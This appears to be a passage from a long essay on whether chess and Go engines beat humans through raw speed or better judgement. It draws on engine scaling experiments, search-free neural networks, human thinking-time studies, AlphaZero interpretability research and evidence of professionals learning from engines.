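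Deep Blue examined more than 200,000 times as many positions as Stockfish needs to reach Kasparov's level. Nearly all of that reduction comes from better choices about which positions to examine and better judgement of them, so it counts as quality rather than faster computation. The comparison is rough, because the two programs count positions differently and six games are too few to measure Deep Blue's strength precisely. But a tenfold error in either direction would hardly change the conclusion.

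### What a doubling is worth

Programmers often assume that an engine gains 70 points when its speed doubles. H. G. Muller gives the rule as a formula in *ELO rating and thinking time*, where T₁ is the old thinking time and T₂ the new one:

gain ≈ 100 × ln(T₂ / T₁)

The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so doubling the computation adds 69 points. At roughly 70 points per doubling, an engine needs about 7.1 doublings, or roughly 140 times the computation, to gain 500 points.

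Stockfish 8 comes fairly close to the rule on average. In Hippke's second experiment, it lost exactly 500 points over eight halvings, from 17.5 million nodes per move down to 68,000, for an average of about 63 points per halving. But the loss per halving was much smaller at the top of this range than at the bottom. Each row in the table has a quarter as many nodes as the row above.

| Nodes per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 | Points lost since the row above |
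|---|---|---|
| 17,500,000 | 3302 | |
| 4,400,000 | 3268 | 34 |
| 1,100,000 | 3205 | 63 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 175 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 228 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 363 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 536 |

Hippke measured each drop in rating by playing Stockfish against a slower copy of itself. Such games tend to exaggerate differences, so the real ratings at the bottom of the table are probably somewhat higher.

The pattern changes again at very small numbers of nodes. In *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, Stockfish gained only 111 points when its node limit rose from 200 to 400, but 404 points when it rose from 800 to 1,600. After that, each doubling added less than the one before. An engine with a few hundred nodes can't check even the obvious replies to most of its moves, and a few hundred more don't help much. Once it can look a couple of moves ahead, it stops losing pieces to simple tactics.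 Later doublings prevent rarer and subtler mistakes.

Stronger engines also gain less than weaker ones from a doubling of thinking time. The tests in *time odds matches* (2021) started eleven engines at one second per move and repeatedly doubled the time to sixteen seconds. Stockfish 14 gained between 15 and 38 points per doubling, while Fruit, about a thousand points weaker, gained between 112 and 124. Uri Blass wrote in the TalkChess thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026) that top engines now gain almost nothing from a doubling.

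Draws account for some of this. Stockfish 14 drew 83% to 89% of its games against a copy with twice the time, while Fruit drew 36% to 44%. The measured lead also depends heavily on the openings. In the Stockfish project's one-minute games, version 17 led version 14 by 72 points from ordinary openings and by 164 from openings that favoured one side. The engines and the time limit were the same, so the difference comes entirely from how often the weaker engine could hold a draw. For the strongest engines, the extra time the weaker one needs to score 50% is therefore a more informative measure than the lead in points.

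These experiments treat a faster computer and a longer search as equivalent, which is correct for a program that does one step at a time. In chess, adding processors can replace most of a speed advantage, but not all of it. Stockfish gained 218 points when the project's testers gave it eight times as long on one processor thread, and 179 points when they gave it eight threads and no extra time. Deep Blue relied more on the number of its chips, 480, than on their speed.

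### An old engine on a new computer

The reverse experiment is to run an old program on modern hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, on a modern computer against Stockfish 14. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, though it should have nearly caught up if speed were what mattered.

Because Rebel lost every game, the match gives only a lower limit on the gap between the engines. Rebel was rated 2415 on a 1990s Pentium, and the previous version of Stockfish was rated 3544 on a modern machine. The Elo formula predicts that a player 1,129 points behind will draw about three games in a thousand. Rebel drew none, even on a computer many times faster than the Pentium. The formula is unreliable for such lopsided pairings, and Rebel had to run through a software adaptor, so the result doesn't prove that the faster computer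 was no help, but it does show that the extra speed did not come close to closing the gap.

Hippke got a more exact answer by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as Stockfish 13, but a good desktop processor had become only about eight times as fast in the meantime. With eight times the computation, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points.

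From this he concluded that hardware explains 30% to 50% of the progress in those years. He got the upper figure by dividing 189 by 379, the number of points between the two versions on the CCRL list. But CCRL tests engines on equal hardware, so the 379 points are what the programmers added, and the 189 points from faster processors come on top. Hardware's share is then

189 / (189 + 379) ≈ 33%

In games between versions of Stockfish, the gap was 631 Elo points instead of 379, which would reduce hardware's share to 23%. If the gains are counted in doublings instead of Elo points, hardware's share is 38%, because processors contributed three doublings (a factor of 8) and programmers five (a factor of 32). By all these measures, better programs contributed more than faster computers between 2013 and 2021. Hippke tested only games of half a minute or less.

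The advantage of a better program seems to grow when both sides have more time. According to the project's data, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17, released three years later, to play level with it in ten-second games, and about sixteen times as long in one-minute games. A faster computer is therefore a poor substitute for a better program in long games, where people play best.

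Part of the improvement comes from the search. Stockfish 10 examines about 338 times as many nodes as Stockfish 17 to reach a nominal depth of 49 half-moves, though the depths aren't quite equivalent because newer versions skip more moves. The rest comes from the evaluation. Since 2020 Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network instead of rules written and tuned by people. The blogger who tested Stockfish 13 measured the network's effect by switching it off and keeping the search the same. At large node counts, the version with hand-written rules needed sixteen times as many nodes to play as well as the version with the network. The network takes about twice as long per position, which reduces its advantage in a real game, but the version using it still came out 50 to 60 points ahead.

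The best-known estimate in favour of hardware comes from *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which covers 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The computing power they used grew by a factor of about 100 million over that period. Each tenfold increase went with 242 extra rating points, or 73 per doubling, which agrees well with the programmers' rule. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, and Thompson and his colleagues attributed the remaining 12% to other causes, such as better algorithms. In Go, computing power accounted for 49% of the variation, based on 104 data points.

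The 88% is not hardware's share of the progress, because computers and programs both improved steadily over those six decades. A calculation that includes only computing power also captures the effects of anything else that rose at the same time. Thompson and colleagues argue that engineers' own experiments show that computing power improves play, and it plainly does. But those experiments don't show that it was nearly the only cause of the progress, and the paper cites Hippke's finding that a modern program running on a 486 could have matched Kasparov.

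Stockfish 8 seems to be much stronger than the best programs of 1997 even at equal node counts. In 1997 Chessmaster 5000, a leading program for home computers, evaluated 15,000 to 20,000 moves per second, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*. That is around 3 million nodes in a three-minute turn. With that many nodes, Stockfish 8 has a rating of about 3250, while the best program on the SSDF list in 1997 had 2418. The two ratings come from different lists and the node count from a third program, so the difference of roughly 800 points could be off by a couple of hundred. Speed can't explain the difference, because the comparison gives both sides the same number of nodes.

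### People with more time

Giving the person longer to think can also offset an engine's advantage in speed. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has measured how much time matters by having engines grade people's moves and converting the grades into ratings. In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (2025), he estimates that people play 240 rating points worse in rapid chess than in classical chess, and 575 points worse in blitz, each give or take about 25. For the first sixty moves, a player has about 150 minutes in classical chess, 25 in rapid and 5 in blitz.

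Going from blitz to rapid multiplies the time by five and adds 335 points, or about 144 per doubling. Going from rapid to classical multiplies it by six and adds 240, or about 93 per doubling. People therefore gain more from a doubling than strong engines do, but their gains also shrink as the time increases. *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) gives his earlier, slightly different figures, with a loss of 280 to 290 points at the World Rapid Championships. The best players may also lose less strength than most in faster games. Magnus Carlsen's three rapid games in the 2018 world championship tiebreak were rated at 2945, higher than his classical games in the same match, though with a margin of error of 190 points.

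In the odds games against Leela Chess Zero, about twenty times as much thinking time improved the human side's results by about 600 rating points, which suggests an effect of similar size.

In Regan's data, players rated 2000 to 2200 played at a level of 2860 on moves that took them at most thirty seconds, but at 1460 on moves that took five to ten minutes. The long thought probably didn't cause the worse moves, since people play obvious moves quickly and stop to think when they are in trouble. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) examined more than 12 million online games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* and found that players think longer in positions where a deeper search makes more difference. They also cite several studies in which both experts and novices chose better moves when they had more time.

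Whether a person could catch an engine by thinking longer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra time shrinks. If each doubling beyond the classical time limit kept adding 93 points, making up a gap of 700 points would take about 7.5 doublings, or 465 hours of thought per game, which is two months of eight-hour days. A gap of 1,200 points would take nearly 20,000 hours, or almost seven years of eight-hour days. But the gain per doubling fell by about a third between blitz and classical chess. If it kept falling at that rate, even unlimited time would add only a little over 400 points, too few to close either gap. Two measured steps are a weak basis for this extrapolation, and an engine that thinks during the opponent's turn would also benefit from the extra time.

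Days of thought once let a human make up for slower calculation. Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, searched about 700,000 positions per second and in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Yet it lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, an international master, one rank below grandmaster. Campbell and colleagues concluded that Valvo had looked significantly further ahead than the machine. He can have examined only a tiny fraction as many positions, so he must have chosen them much better. The loss persuaded the team to make Deep Blue's search more selective.

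Correspondence chess players have days for each move and may use notes and a board, but the international correspondence federation also lets them use engines, so their modern games don't show how people without engines would do against today's engines if given more time. Kasparov's 1999 game against the World doesn't show this either, because both sides had plenty of time and the World's voters could consult engines. More than 50,000 people voted on the moves against him over four months, with a day for each move, and Kasparov won after 62 moves. The game does suggest that thousands of weaker players who pool their ideas can give a champion a hard fight without beating him.

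### What the speed explanation covers

Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of chess fits Stockfish well. Stockfish wins because it can examine millions of positions in the time a grandmaster examines a few dozen. When limited to 4,300 nodes per move, still many more positions than a person considers, Stockfish 8 plays like a good club player. With a hundred, it would play very badly. Kasparov got far more out of each position he examined than Stockfish does, so the human would play better if both examined the same number.

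But faster computation doesn't explain how the engines got so far ahead. The number of positions a machine needs to examine to play at world-championship level fell from about 23 billion to under 100,000 in about twenty years. Faster computers contributed to that drop only indirectly, by helping programmers test each change over thousands of games and train neural networks on large amounts of data. The number could keep falling, and engines built around larger neural networks already need far fewer positions than Stockfish.

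If faster computation explains the engines' lead, a grandmaster with months for each game should play about as well as an engine with a few minutes. This is doubtful because extra time helps less and less, though nobody has run the experiment. A defender of the ceiling thesis could answer that people tire, lose track of long variations and overlook things they have already worked out. That is true, but these are failings of memory and attention, and a person with them would still play worse than the engine however fast they thought.

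## How well do engines play with little or no search?

If an engine still beats people when it examines no more positions than they do, speed can't explain its lead. Stockfish fails this test badly, but its programmers gave it a small, quick evaluation because they expected it to examine millions of positions. Engines like Leela Chess Zero instead use a large neural network that takes much longer to evaluate each position. When they examine only one position per move, the best of these engines seem to play about as well as an ordinary grandmaster. With a few hundred positions per move, they are probably stronger than any person has ever been.

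### How many positions people examine

In a study published in 1946, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move, which made it possible to count the positions they mentioned. Five of the world's best grandmasters averaged 35 positions in about ten minutes, according to *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998). Gobet repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players. The masters among them averaged 58 positions and the good club players 57, but the masters considered only about three first moves, compared with six or seven for the club players, and chose better moves.

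Campitelli and Gobet (2004) found that strong masters given very complex positions sometimes searched ten times as much as in earlier studies, which would mean several hundred positions. *Expertise in complex decision making*, by Connors, Burns and Campitelli, found that today's players search substantially faster than those in previous studies. ChessBase's *The Adventure of Chess Programming (Part 2)* gives a looser estimate that a grandmaster works out one or two continuations per second, or up to 360 in three minutes. A fair limit for the engine is therefore between 35 and several hundred positions per move.

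These counts include only the positions that players consciously consider. Much of a grandmaster's skill seems to lie in what they recognise before they search. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that when a top grandmaster faced half a dozen grandmasters at once, with little time to look ahead, he played only slightly worse than in ordinary tournament games.

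### How self-play trains a network

AlphaZero and Leela each use a single neural network to give every legal move a probability (the policy) and to estimate how the game will end (the evaluation).

The search adds positions one at a time. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + P × √N / (1 + n)

where P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has already tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves together, and Q is the average evaluation of the positions it led to, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. (Real engines multiply the second term by a constant.) Suppose the search has tried one move seven times, with P = 0.6 and Q = 0.50, and another twice, with P = 0.3 and Q = 0.48. The first scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 3/8, or about 0.73, and the second 0.48 + 0.3 × 3/3 = 0.78. The search therefore tries the second move next, even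 though its evaluation is slightly lower. A move with a tiny probability may never get a try.

Training starts with a random network that plays against itself, usually searching several hundred positions before each move. Because the search examines replies, its choices are generally better than the network's first guesses. The training program then moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its evaluations closer to the game results. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a new network on games in which Leela had searched 600 positions per move. Such a network learns to find, without searching, many of the moves that its predecessor needed 600 positions to find.

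AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish showed how much a good network can reduce the search an engine needs. In 2017 AlphaZero won 28 games out of 100 and drew the rest, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory and an unusual time limit. Stockfish had better conditions in a second match, which DeepMind published in *Science* in 2018. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6, examining 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. At that rate it still examined more than ten million positions in three minutes, so neither match compares AlphaZero with a person on equal terms.

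### One position per move

In Go, the network alone falls well short of the best professionals. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero's network at 3055 when it played its first choice without search, more than 2,000 points below the full system. The best professionals, at about 3600, would have beaten the network about 24 times out of 25. A short search made up the difference. After a day and a half of training, a smaller AlphaGo Zero that searched 1,600 positions per move, taking 0.4 seconds, overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

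Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt in chess, described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games from Lichess, a chess website, and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second each. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the evaluations. It scores each legal move once, which takes about thirty passes through the network per turn, and plays the best one without searching through the opponent's replies. It can't be playing from memory, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess.

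The program sees only the current position, so it can't plan to avoid a draw by repetition. When several moves win easily, it may switch between plans and never finish the game, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in such cases. It also makes occasional tactical mistakes. Its Lichess rating against other programs was only 2299, perhaps because programs exploit these mistakes more reliably than people do, or because people and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings aren't comparable.

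Ruoss and colleagues called the program grandmaster-level because of its 2895 rating. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think this goes too far, because nobody has tested such a network at classical time limits and online ratings run well above tournament ratings. Apart from online blitz, they know of only one set of games against a person. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Leela's network won all five of those games against a player rated above 2100.

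Ruoss et al. and Monroe et al. also ran tournaments between programs. Both teams fixed the rating of DeepMind's transformer at 2299, so their results are roughly comparable.

| Program | Network passes per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1 | 1777 |
| Leela, older policy network only | 1 | 2292 |
| Leela, Chessformer policy network only | 1 | 2374 |
| DeepMind's transformer | about 30 | 2299 |
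| Leela, Chessformer evaluation of each legal move | about 30 | 2466 |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 | 2470 |
| Leela, older network with search | 400 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per move | | 2935 |

Since then, play without search has improved only slightly. Miłosz and colleagues gave the Chessformer network further self-play training in which it had to choose moves without search, and it gained about 17 points. Long forced sequences remain difficult. Before this training, the network solved 99.9% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move, 77% with a checkmate in four and 58% with a checkmate in five. When it failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time, so even a short search should correct many of its errors.

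### A few hundred positions

No published match seems to have limited an engine to the number of positions a person can examine and tested it against grandmasters, but the table allows a rough estimate. With 400 positions per move, Leela's older network finished 77 points behind Stockfish 16, which can examine more than a million positions in 1.5 seconds. In Hippke's experiments, the older Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3200 with 1.1 million positions per move, on a scale linked to human ratings. That would put Leela with 400 positions at about 3100, more than 200 points above Carlsen's record rating.

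By the same calculation, the older network is rated about 2560 with one position per move, the level of an ordinary grandmaster. If each doubling of the number of positions adds the same number of points, it would need about thirty per move to match Carlsen at his best. Any step in this calculation could be off by 100 points, so it is unclear which of them would win at thirty positions. The estimate for 400 positions is safer. Stockfish 16 is stronger than Stockfish 8 when both search the same number of positions, and the Chessformer network later added more than 100 points to Leela's strength with search, so today's figure could well be higher. But engine ratings may exaggerate engines' lead over people.

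Leela therefore seems to have a quality advantage over the best players at the upper end of the range for how many positions humans examine, and perhaps none at the lower end. Most of its strength still comes from search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Leela at full strength had a CCRL rating of 3444 in April 2026, roughly 900 points above the estimate for a single position. The engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gained even more from search, rising from 1658 with its policy network alone to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

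### Networks trained on people's games

Leela learned from self-play and DeepMind's transformer from Stockfish, so neither tests the argument that programs trained on people's games will not play much better than those people. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Transcendence* by training small language models on Lichess games between players below a chosen rating. The training data contained the written moves but no boards, rules or player ratings. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

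The improvement comes from how a model picks its move. Training teaches it how often the players in its data would choose each move. If it copies those frequencies, its expected result is the average of the players' results, so it can't do better than the best of them. A setting called temperature changes the frequencies by raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose 50% of players find the right move, 30% choose one blunder and 20% choose another. The model plays the right move half the time at temperature 1, about 66% of the time at 0.5, and more than 99% of the time at 0.1. Near zero it always plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted.

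A vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the group rated up to 1500, and they think this is why the third model didn't outperform the players it was trained on. It is also possible that a small network that isn't shown the board can't get much beyond 1500, whichever players' games it learns from. Where voting did help, most of the gain came from a few positions in which it avoided a serious error. Zhang and colleagues say that averaging out errors like this is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

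Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied this and two other ways for a model to surpass its teachers. They trained a language model on texts by simulated experts about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, because the experts gave the same right answers but different wrong ones. If the experts share misconceptions, the model can surpass them only if they write more about the subjects they know, so that most of the text on each subject is reliable. A model can also combine facts from two experts to answer a question that neither could answer alone. This last method comes closest to reasoning, but it still requires each fact to be known by at least one expert.

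A chess network can become quite strong by learning from human games. Maia-3, a network by Monroe and colleagues, learned to predict people's moves in Lichess blitz games. *CHSM8* (2026) places it in a group of search-free models rated 2230 to 2580 in games against Stockfish, which also includes DeepMind's transformers. But self-play produces stronger players. DeepMind trained a Go network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, overtook it within a day, even though the human-trained network was better at predicting people's moves.

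### Operations, energy and training games

The main objection to counting positions is that a neural network does a great deal of arithmetic on each one. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million adjustable numbers and applies most of them at each of the 64 squares, or roughly 3 billion operations per position. At 60,000 positions per second, that is nearly 200 trillion operations per second, while Stockfish's 44 processor cores probably did less than a trillion. AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but did hundreds of times as much arithmetic, so by this count Stockfish was more efficient.

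A third way to compare the two engines is by energy use. AlphaZero ran on ordinary processors like Stockfish's plus four specialised chips that together drew at most about 300 watts, so its machine used perhaps two or three times as much power. But AlphaZero won even when DeepMind gave it only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so it seems to have played better with less energy.

The engine compares better with a person when we count operations. A single pass through the Chessformer network takes 7.6 billion operations, so 400 passes take about 3 trillion. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that a computer would probably need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second to match the human brain. Even the lowest figure gives 1,800 trillion operations over three minutes, or 600 times what the network uses. Such estimates are very rough, and only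 part of the brain works on the chess position, but the network would still use fewer operations even if that part were only a hundredth.

The self-play engine rated 3251 probably also uses less energy per move than a grandmaster who thinks for three minutes. It needed less than five seconds for its 100,000 searches, on a graphics card that draws about 220 watts. That is at most 1,100 joules per move, or perhaps 2,000 with the rest of the computer. The grandmaster's brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3,600 joules in three minutes.

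These figures leave out training, which can replace much of the search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured this tradeoff in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. An engine trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about a fifteenth as much computation during the game, down to a minimum of one position per move. If the same rate held in chess, an engine that needed 3,000 positions per move would need 200 after ten times the training, and 13 after a hundred times. Developers train an engine once and can then run any number of copies.

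AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours on about 5,000 chips. At up to 75 watts each, the chips used at most about 3,400 kilowatt-hours, not counting the computers around them. A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in twenty years, so the chips used at most roughly as much energy as a grandmaster's brain does by age twenty. But AlphaZero learned from 44 million games, while someone who played or studied fifty games a day for twenty years would see only 365,000.

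People also learn from games that others have already analysed. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves, and describe this knowledge as compiled search, the product of decades of work by many players. A policy network is also compiled search, but training it takes many more games. Grandmasters are still well ahead of AlphaZero on Chollet's measure, which is how much skill a system gains from its experience.

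## Do engines know things that people did not, and can people learn them?

People have learned from engines in both chess and Go, and how much more they could learn matters for the ceiling thesis. If the best players can learn everything an engine has discovered, they may have missed it only because they hadn't had enough time. If they can't learn some of it even with good teaching, then the engine is also ahead in understanding.

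Successful teaching is the weaker evidence of the two, because being able to learn an idea doesn't show that one could have discovered it. Students learn calculus in a year, though hardly any of them could have invented it. People might also be able to learn any single idea an engine uses, but not all of them in one lifetime, in which case the engine would have a scale advantage in memory.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

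AlphaZero never saw a human game, so its network shows what a program can learn about chess on its own. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched the network for concepts that people use. They recorded its internal numbers for up to 100,000 positions from human games. For each concept, such as king safety or whether a player still has both bishops, they looked for a weighted sum of those numbers that would predict it. If the sum also predicts the concept in new positions, the network holds that information in a form that is easy to read off.

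They found many human concepts in this way. Most were barely detectable for the first 3% of training and then appeared quickly. After about an eighth of training, the network's evaluations implied piece values close to those beginners learn. The network also settled on familiar openings. When White starts by moving the king's pawn two squares, Black has twenty legal replies, four of them classical favourites. The untrained network gave those four a combined probability of 20%, and a short period of training raised that to 80%.

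DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and go* describes the program as "unconstrained by the norms of human play". A sceptic could answer that it mostly rediscovered human theory in hours instead of centuries, so its advantage would be speed. The order in which it learned also looks familiar. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of McGrath's co-authors, compared games between versions from different stages of training. The earliest version misjudged the pieces' value, and later ones improved mainly at judging attacks on the king.

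AlphaZero's opening preferences also suggest that an engine's strong preference isn't always knowledge. In the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two gave the other reply nearly as much. This difference probably comes more from chance events in training than from anything about chess.

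But this method can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. The human concepts appeared mainly in the first half of the network's layers, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of what they found in the later ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a chess transformer, where human concepts could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. This decline is not enough to show that a network has found anything new. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, or they may just be turning familiar ideas into a choice of move.

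### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it favours and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights, v, such that at every step t

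v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of the network's internal numbers after t moves of the favoured line, z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Suppose the network had only three internal numbers. Along the favoured line they are (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 6, 1), and along the rejected line they are (2, 1, 4) and then (3, 2, 0). The first number is the same in both lines, and the third is higher first in the rejected line and then in the favoured one. Only the second is always higher in the favoured line, so the weights (0, 1, 0) are enough to separate the two lines. The real layers have thousands of numbers, and the method is designed to make most of their weights zero.

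Many of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. For the first, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually missed the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For the second, they checked whether AlphaZero's games captured the concept better than grandmasters' games did. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

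Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
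|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of eleven puzzles imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. With an error of 0.3, the gain would still be statistically significant, though not by much.

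The cause of the gain is also unclear. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier, or that the players may have learned to look for strange moves. When they trained the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the concept puzzles with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

The puzzles show more clearly what was new. In one, the grandmaster moved White's bishop immediately to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, so that Black pushes a pawn to drive it away, and then retreats to that square. The pawn move weakens Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but the grandmaster missed that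 the two ideas could be combined in this position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it, and two of four afterwards.

Strong players can also work out an engine's reasons on their own. In *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes an AlphaZero plan to swing a rook across the board. It took him a while to understand the plan because his other engines rated it poorly. He worked out how AlphaZero would have answered the most natural defence, and later confirmed this by checking with AlphaZero.

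People can learn some of what AlphaZero found, but the experiment can't show whether they could learn all of it. Schut and colleagues deliberately picked concepts that a weaker network could learn from a few examples, and even then the grandmasters missed more than half of the puzzles after studying. They might have done better with more time or a chance to try their own moves against AlphaZero. Tablebases contain better candidates for knowledge that people can't learn. Some seven-piece positions take more than 500 moves to win, and for long stretches even grandmasters can see no plan in the moves.

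### Move 37 and Go after AlphaGo

The most famous machine move in Go is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, although traditional teaching held that such a move gave the opponent too much territory along the side. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Someone choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have been about thirty times as likely to play there.

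The figure is an estimate of how often people would play the move, not how hard it is to understand. AlphaGo gave similar odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only game he won. Lee found that move at the board, so a person can still find a move that people almost never play.

Ke Jie drew a more drastic conclusion after his own losses to AlphaGo. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". The version that beat him did not play perfectly either, since AlphaGo Zero defeated it by 89 games to 11 a few months later.

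Go professionals began to improve once they could study with strong engines at home. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that move quality was fairly stable until a free engine based on deep learning appeared in 2017. Move quality, measured by how much each move changed the chance of winning, rose by more than half a percentage point within a year. The gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

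A natural experiment suggests that the engines caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the engines and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

Shin and colleagues (2023) covered a longer period, with 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They measured the quality of a decision by using an engine to compare the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the engine's own choice. They counted a move as novel if it led to a sequence that had not occurred in earlier games. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* summarises the result for 2018 to 2021 as a remarkable increase in new opening ideas, along with better moves. Bilalić and colleagues report that greater novelty went with better decisions once the new engines arrived.

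These results count against the view that people had only lacked time. Professional Go players had spent whole careers on the game, with books, game records and one another's help, and the quality of their moves had hardly changed in the years before 2017. Then they improved within months of starting to learn from engines that played better than they did. A supporter of the ceiling thesis can reply that they would have found the same ideas in another century or two, which is possible but hard to test. The improvement levelled off after two years, by which time people had probably absorbed what was easy to learn from the engines, though the engines were still far ahead.

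### Understanding or memory

Better moves don't prove better understanding, because a player can copy an engine's move without knowing what it is for. *Hybrid social learning* reports that human moves in Go have matched those of an engine like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, and suggests that copying may be the reason. Even a move that is new to the game records may be copied, because a player can find it with an engine at home and memorise it.

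There is direct evidence of chess players memorising engine moves without understanding them. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) analysed 271 hours of commentary on elite tournaments between 2013 and 2024. Players now memorise long opening lines from their engines, and often go wrong soon after the opponent leaves those lines. One commentator at the 2024 world championship called the disconnect between a player's preparation and his own understanding "terrible". Some players choose slightly worse moves early on so that the opponent has to start thinking.

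An engine is also hard to learn from because it gives a move, an evaluation and a line of play, but no reason. When a player doesn't understand an engine's move, the idea behind it may be too hard for people, or nobody may have explained it yet. Chess players did pick up some general ideas without much trouble. Older theory held that advancing the pawns at the edge of the board early in the game was slow, but AlphaZero and Leela did it often, and Anicker writes that grandmasters adopted the strategy almost immediately. In 2019 Magnus Carlsen said that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style".

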